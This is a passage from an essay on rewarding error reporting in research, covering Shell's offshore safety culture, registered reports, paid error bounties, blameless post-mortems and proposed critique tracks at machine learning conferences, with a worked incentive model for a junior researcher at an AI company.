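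GBH's *Invisibilia* (2016) identifies the company as Shell and describes a more drastic part of the change. While Shell was building its Ursa platform, more than a hundred workers attended sessions that ran from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. They told one another about failed relationships and alcoholic parents, and some wept. One manager briefly forgot his own name and had to see a doctor. Few research companies would want to copy these sessions, and the study can't separate their effect from that of the new promotions.

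### Whether the programme reduced accidents

The company's accident rate fell by 84%, while its production reached a record high. The fall took fifteen years, according to *Roughnecks learn to learn from mistakes* (2011), and the figure covers the whole company, not only the two platforms. Ely and Meyerson had no control group, so they could not tell how far accidents would have fallen without the programme.

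Accidents at the company might have fallen a long way anyway. Velez writes in *Industry standards result in improved offshore safety* that injury and illness rates across the US offshore industry dropped by almost 49% between 1996 and 2001. At that pace, the industry's rate after fifteen years would have been 0.51³, or 13%, of its starting level. That 87% fall is slightly more than the company achieved. The comparison is rough, because the industry may not have kept up the pace and the two periods may not match. Velez was also a Shell manager writing on behalf of the industry, though he used government figures. But he mentions other plausible causes of the drop, such as remotely operated equipment that keeps workers away from hazards.

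The evidence that behaviour changed is better, because the researchers observed the new behaviour directly. But they arrived years after the programme began, so they relied on the men's memories of the old culture. Workers who disliked the new culture may also have left. A company could test such a programme properly by introducing it on randomly chosen platforms first and comparing them with the rest.

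According to The Psychologist, Ely and Meyerson suggested that if men could drop the macho act on an oil platform, they should be able to do so anywhere, including in science. That assumes the most macho workplace is the hardest to change, but Ely told Harvard Magazine that offices might be harder. The men lived on the platforms for two weeks at a time and cared a lot about "not losing legs," whereas a machine learning researcher who keeps quiet about a risk mostly endangers strangers.

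### Credit before the results are known

Journals usually decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results, which gives researchers a reason to want impressive results. A registered report removes that reason. The researchers submit their question and methods before they collect any data, while reviewers can still ask for changes such as a larger sample. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish whatever the study finds, provided the researchers follow the plan and justify any departures from it.

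*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

A short calculation shows how much selection could lie behind that gap. Suppose psychologists' hypotheses succeed 44% of the time in general, and journals publish every success but only a share x of the failures. To produce 96% positive results, x has to satisfy

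0.44 / (0.44 + 0.56x) = 0.96,

which gives x ≈ 0.03. About 97% of failures would never appear in print as failures, because researchers abandoned them, journals rejected them, or someone reanalysed the data until the result looked positive.

The true figure is probably less extreme. Authors choose whether to write a registered report, and may prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt, such as a surprising claim they want to recheck. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a much smaller gap between psychology papers whose authors had recorded their plans in advance and those whose authors had not (64% positive against 79%). Many of the studies with recorded plans had no promise of publication, so that promise may affect the share of positive results more than recording a plan does. However, the two comparisons used different samples.

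An AI company could apply the idea to its capability tests. Before each test, managers would approve the number of attempts and the stopping rule. They would then give the team credit for completing the test properly, whatever the result.

### Paying people to find errors

Registered reports reduce the penalty for reporting a disappointing result, but they don't give anyone a reason to check published work. Elson, Hussey and colleagues point out in *ERЯOR* that scientists discover most errors by coincidence and rarely get rewarded for looking. Their programme at the University of Bern, ERROR, borrows software companies' practice of paying outsiders who report security flaws.

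ERROR contacts researchers who have written highly cited papers, mainly in psychology. If they agree to take part, it pays a specialist to check their code, statistics and references. Slashdot's *Pay Researchers To Spot Errors in Published Papers* reports that the checker earns up to 1,000 Swiss francs, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that is larger for more serious errors. Authors receive 250 francs for taking part and can earn a bonus even if the checker finds minor errors. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports a target of 100 papers in four years, which would cost up to 125,000 francs before any bonuses.

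In an early ERROR review, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack found mistakes in a paper by Jan Wessel. Both discussed the mistakes openly in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, but the editor of the journal that had published the paper saw no need for a correction. Few authors respond to ERROR's invitations, and those who do are probably more careful than average or less worried about their reputations. The programme therefore can't show how common errors are in the rest of the literature.

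Payment may still get people to check work when anonymity does not. Ruben Arslan, one of ERROR's founders, set up an anonymous form for reporting errors in his own work. He writes in *Bug Bounty Program* that it drew one submission, which led to a published correction. Readers had little to fear from using the form, so most of them had presumably never checked his work. He then offered to pay people for finding errors.

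### Reviews without blame

Software engineers who run large online services often hold a blameless review after a failure. The people involved write down what happened, step by step, including what each of them knew at the time. They look for the conditions that made the mistake easy to make and assign someone to change each one. The company agrees not to punish anyone for what the review reveals.

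In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which stores code for other companies, accidentally deleted a live database while trying to fix a fault, and GitLab lost about six hours of data. Its published review found that routine backups had been failing, a problem that dismissing the engineer would not have fixed. Nobody had noticed the failures because a mail system had rejected the messages reporting them.

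The main drawback of such a review is the time it takes, about 20 hours of work if six people meet for two hours and one of them spends a day writing. The benefit is harder to establish, since most of the praise comes from companies that already hold these reviews. Edmondson's research in hospitals gives a reason to expect one. In *Secret Errors Kill* (Lambert, 2001), she says that when errors stay hidden, an individual may learn from them but the group does not, so a colleague can make the same mistake a week later.

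*Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) contrasts software engineering with academic publishing. Software always has bugs and engineers patch them, whereas a published paper is supposed to be finished, so an error in it can badly damage a career. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* blames this on the lack of a graceful way to correct a paper. A simple way to issue corrections would help even scientists who fear admitting an error more than they need to.

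### Critique tracks at machine learning conferences

The largest machine learning conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a paper or force its authors to withdraw it. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that these conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They describe a researcher who found that a new training method looked good only because its developers had compared it with a badly tuned baseline. The researcher posted this on Twitter but never wrote it up, saying that the field would not value such a paper. They add from experience that a junior researcher who can't reproduce a famous laboratory's result may face unfair criticism and begin to doubt themselves.

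Under the proposal, a conference would create a track for peer-reviewed critiques and link each one to the paper it criticises. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, constructive and about something important, and the original authors could respond. Researchers could also submit criticisms of their own earlier work. The track would give critics some of the conference's prestige.

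One objection is that good critiques already get published. A 2021 paper questioning years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, won an award at a major conference. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticized, and occasionally connected with it. One award-winning paper doesn't refute them, because nobody knows how many sound critiques reviewers rejected or researchers never wrote. But they acknowledge that their evidence is largely anecdotal, and several of them have published refutations and would benefit from the track.

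Critics might also use the track for petty or personal attacks, or make mistakes themselves. One team published a refutation of a method for making image classifiers harder to fool, but later found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues would rely on strict reviewing and replies from the original authors to limit both problems.

The proposal appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, in a new position paper track that accepted 40 of 496 candidates (NeurIPS, 2025). The conference has since adopted narrower measures. For 2026, authors can label a submission "Negative Results", but NeurIPS (2026) sets a high bar for significance and originality. One of its examples is a 2016 paper that overturned a common explanation of why neural networks work on new data. A student's finding that leaked questions had inflated one model's score would probably not qualify.

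NeurIPS has also given an official track to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as a small community experiment in repeating published studies. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes a careful failure to reproduce a result as just as valuable as a confirmation. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* says that a paper must first be accepted by the journal TMLR and is not included in the conference proceedings. The track may not suit a critic who accepts that a result is reproducible but disputes the authors' interpretation of it. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether these papers will help anyone get a job.

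### What the junior researcher would do

A conference paper would come far too late to help in the launch example, but the other ideas could work within a company. At their most discouraged, the junior researcher saw a 35% chance that the flaw was real and a 40% chance that the lead would listen. Fixing the flaw, if it was real, was worth 100.

| Remedy | Expected good, plus any bounty | Expected cost | Speaks? |
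|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 21 | No |
| Test plan agreed in advance | 38 | 9 | Yes |
| Bounty worth 10 | 17.5 | 21 | No |
| Bounty worth 25 | 22.75 | 21 | Yes |
| Blameless review | 14 | 8.25 | Yes |

Under the test plan, which is modelled on a registered report, an unfinished test counts as no result. The researcher no longer has to wonder whether stopping after a tenth of the attempts matters, so their confidence that the flaw is real rises from 35% to, say, 95%. They can also report the flaw without suggesting that the model is dangerous.

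The bounty pays only if the flaw is real, so a researcher who is 35% sure can expect about a third of it on average. The bounty would have to be worth more than 20 to change their decision. A researcher who is 95% sure, as they might be about the leaked test questions, would speak up without a bounty, so bounties may mainly reward people for concerns they would have raised anyway.

A promise of a blameless review might cut the cost of speaking up from 8 to 5 and the embarrassment of a false alarm from 20 to 5. It might also encourage whoever stopped the test to say so. But companies usually hold these reviews after something has gone wrong, and on Tuesday nothing has. The team would have to treat the shortened test as a near miss and review it before Thursday. (All these numbers are invented, so they can't show which remedy works best.)

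### When rewards for criticism go wrong

An annual prize for the best error report won't impress researchers if the company keeps promoting whoever launches fastest. If reporting a flaw lowers a researcher's chance of a promotion worth $50,000 by ten percentage points, the expected loss is $5,000, which a $200 voucher and applause won't offset. On the oil platforms, the Millionaire Club came with a change in who got promoted. A company that copied only the club would be asking people to publicize their mistakes to managers who still held mistakes against them.

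Rewards for finding faults can also direct criticism at the wrong targets. A junior researcher will find it safer to criticise an intern's experiment than the team lead's. If the company pays for each error, a checker will earn more by finding ten slips in an appendix than by spending a week on one doubtful comparison. ERROR avoids some of this by checking only influential papers. A company could similarly choose which results to check by how much depends on them, and assign the checkers itself, so that nobody could accuse a junior researcher of singling out the lead.

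Critics may exaggerate, too. ERROR's bonus grows with the seriousness of the error, and Schaeffer and colleagues want to reward critiques that overturn widely held beliefs. Both are sensible ways to discourage nit-picking, but they give critics a reason to make a flaw sound worse than it is. A team that used such rewards might end up giving prestige to bold critics instead of bold builders.

Teams can discourage exaggeration by rewarding critics for stating accurately how sure they are. Suppose a critic gives a probability r that an error changes the paper's conclusion, and later receives 1 − (1 − r)² points if it does and 1 − r² if it doesn't. A critic who thinks the chance is 30% can expect 0.79 points for saying so, but only 0.43 for claiming 90%. This works only if someone eventually settles the question. A rerun can settle a disputed test score within days, but a claim that a model is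 too dangerous to release may stay unsettled for as long as the company heeds it.
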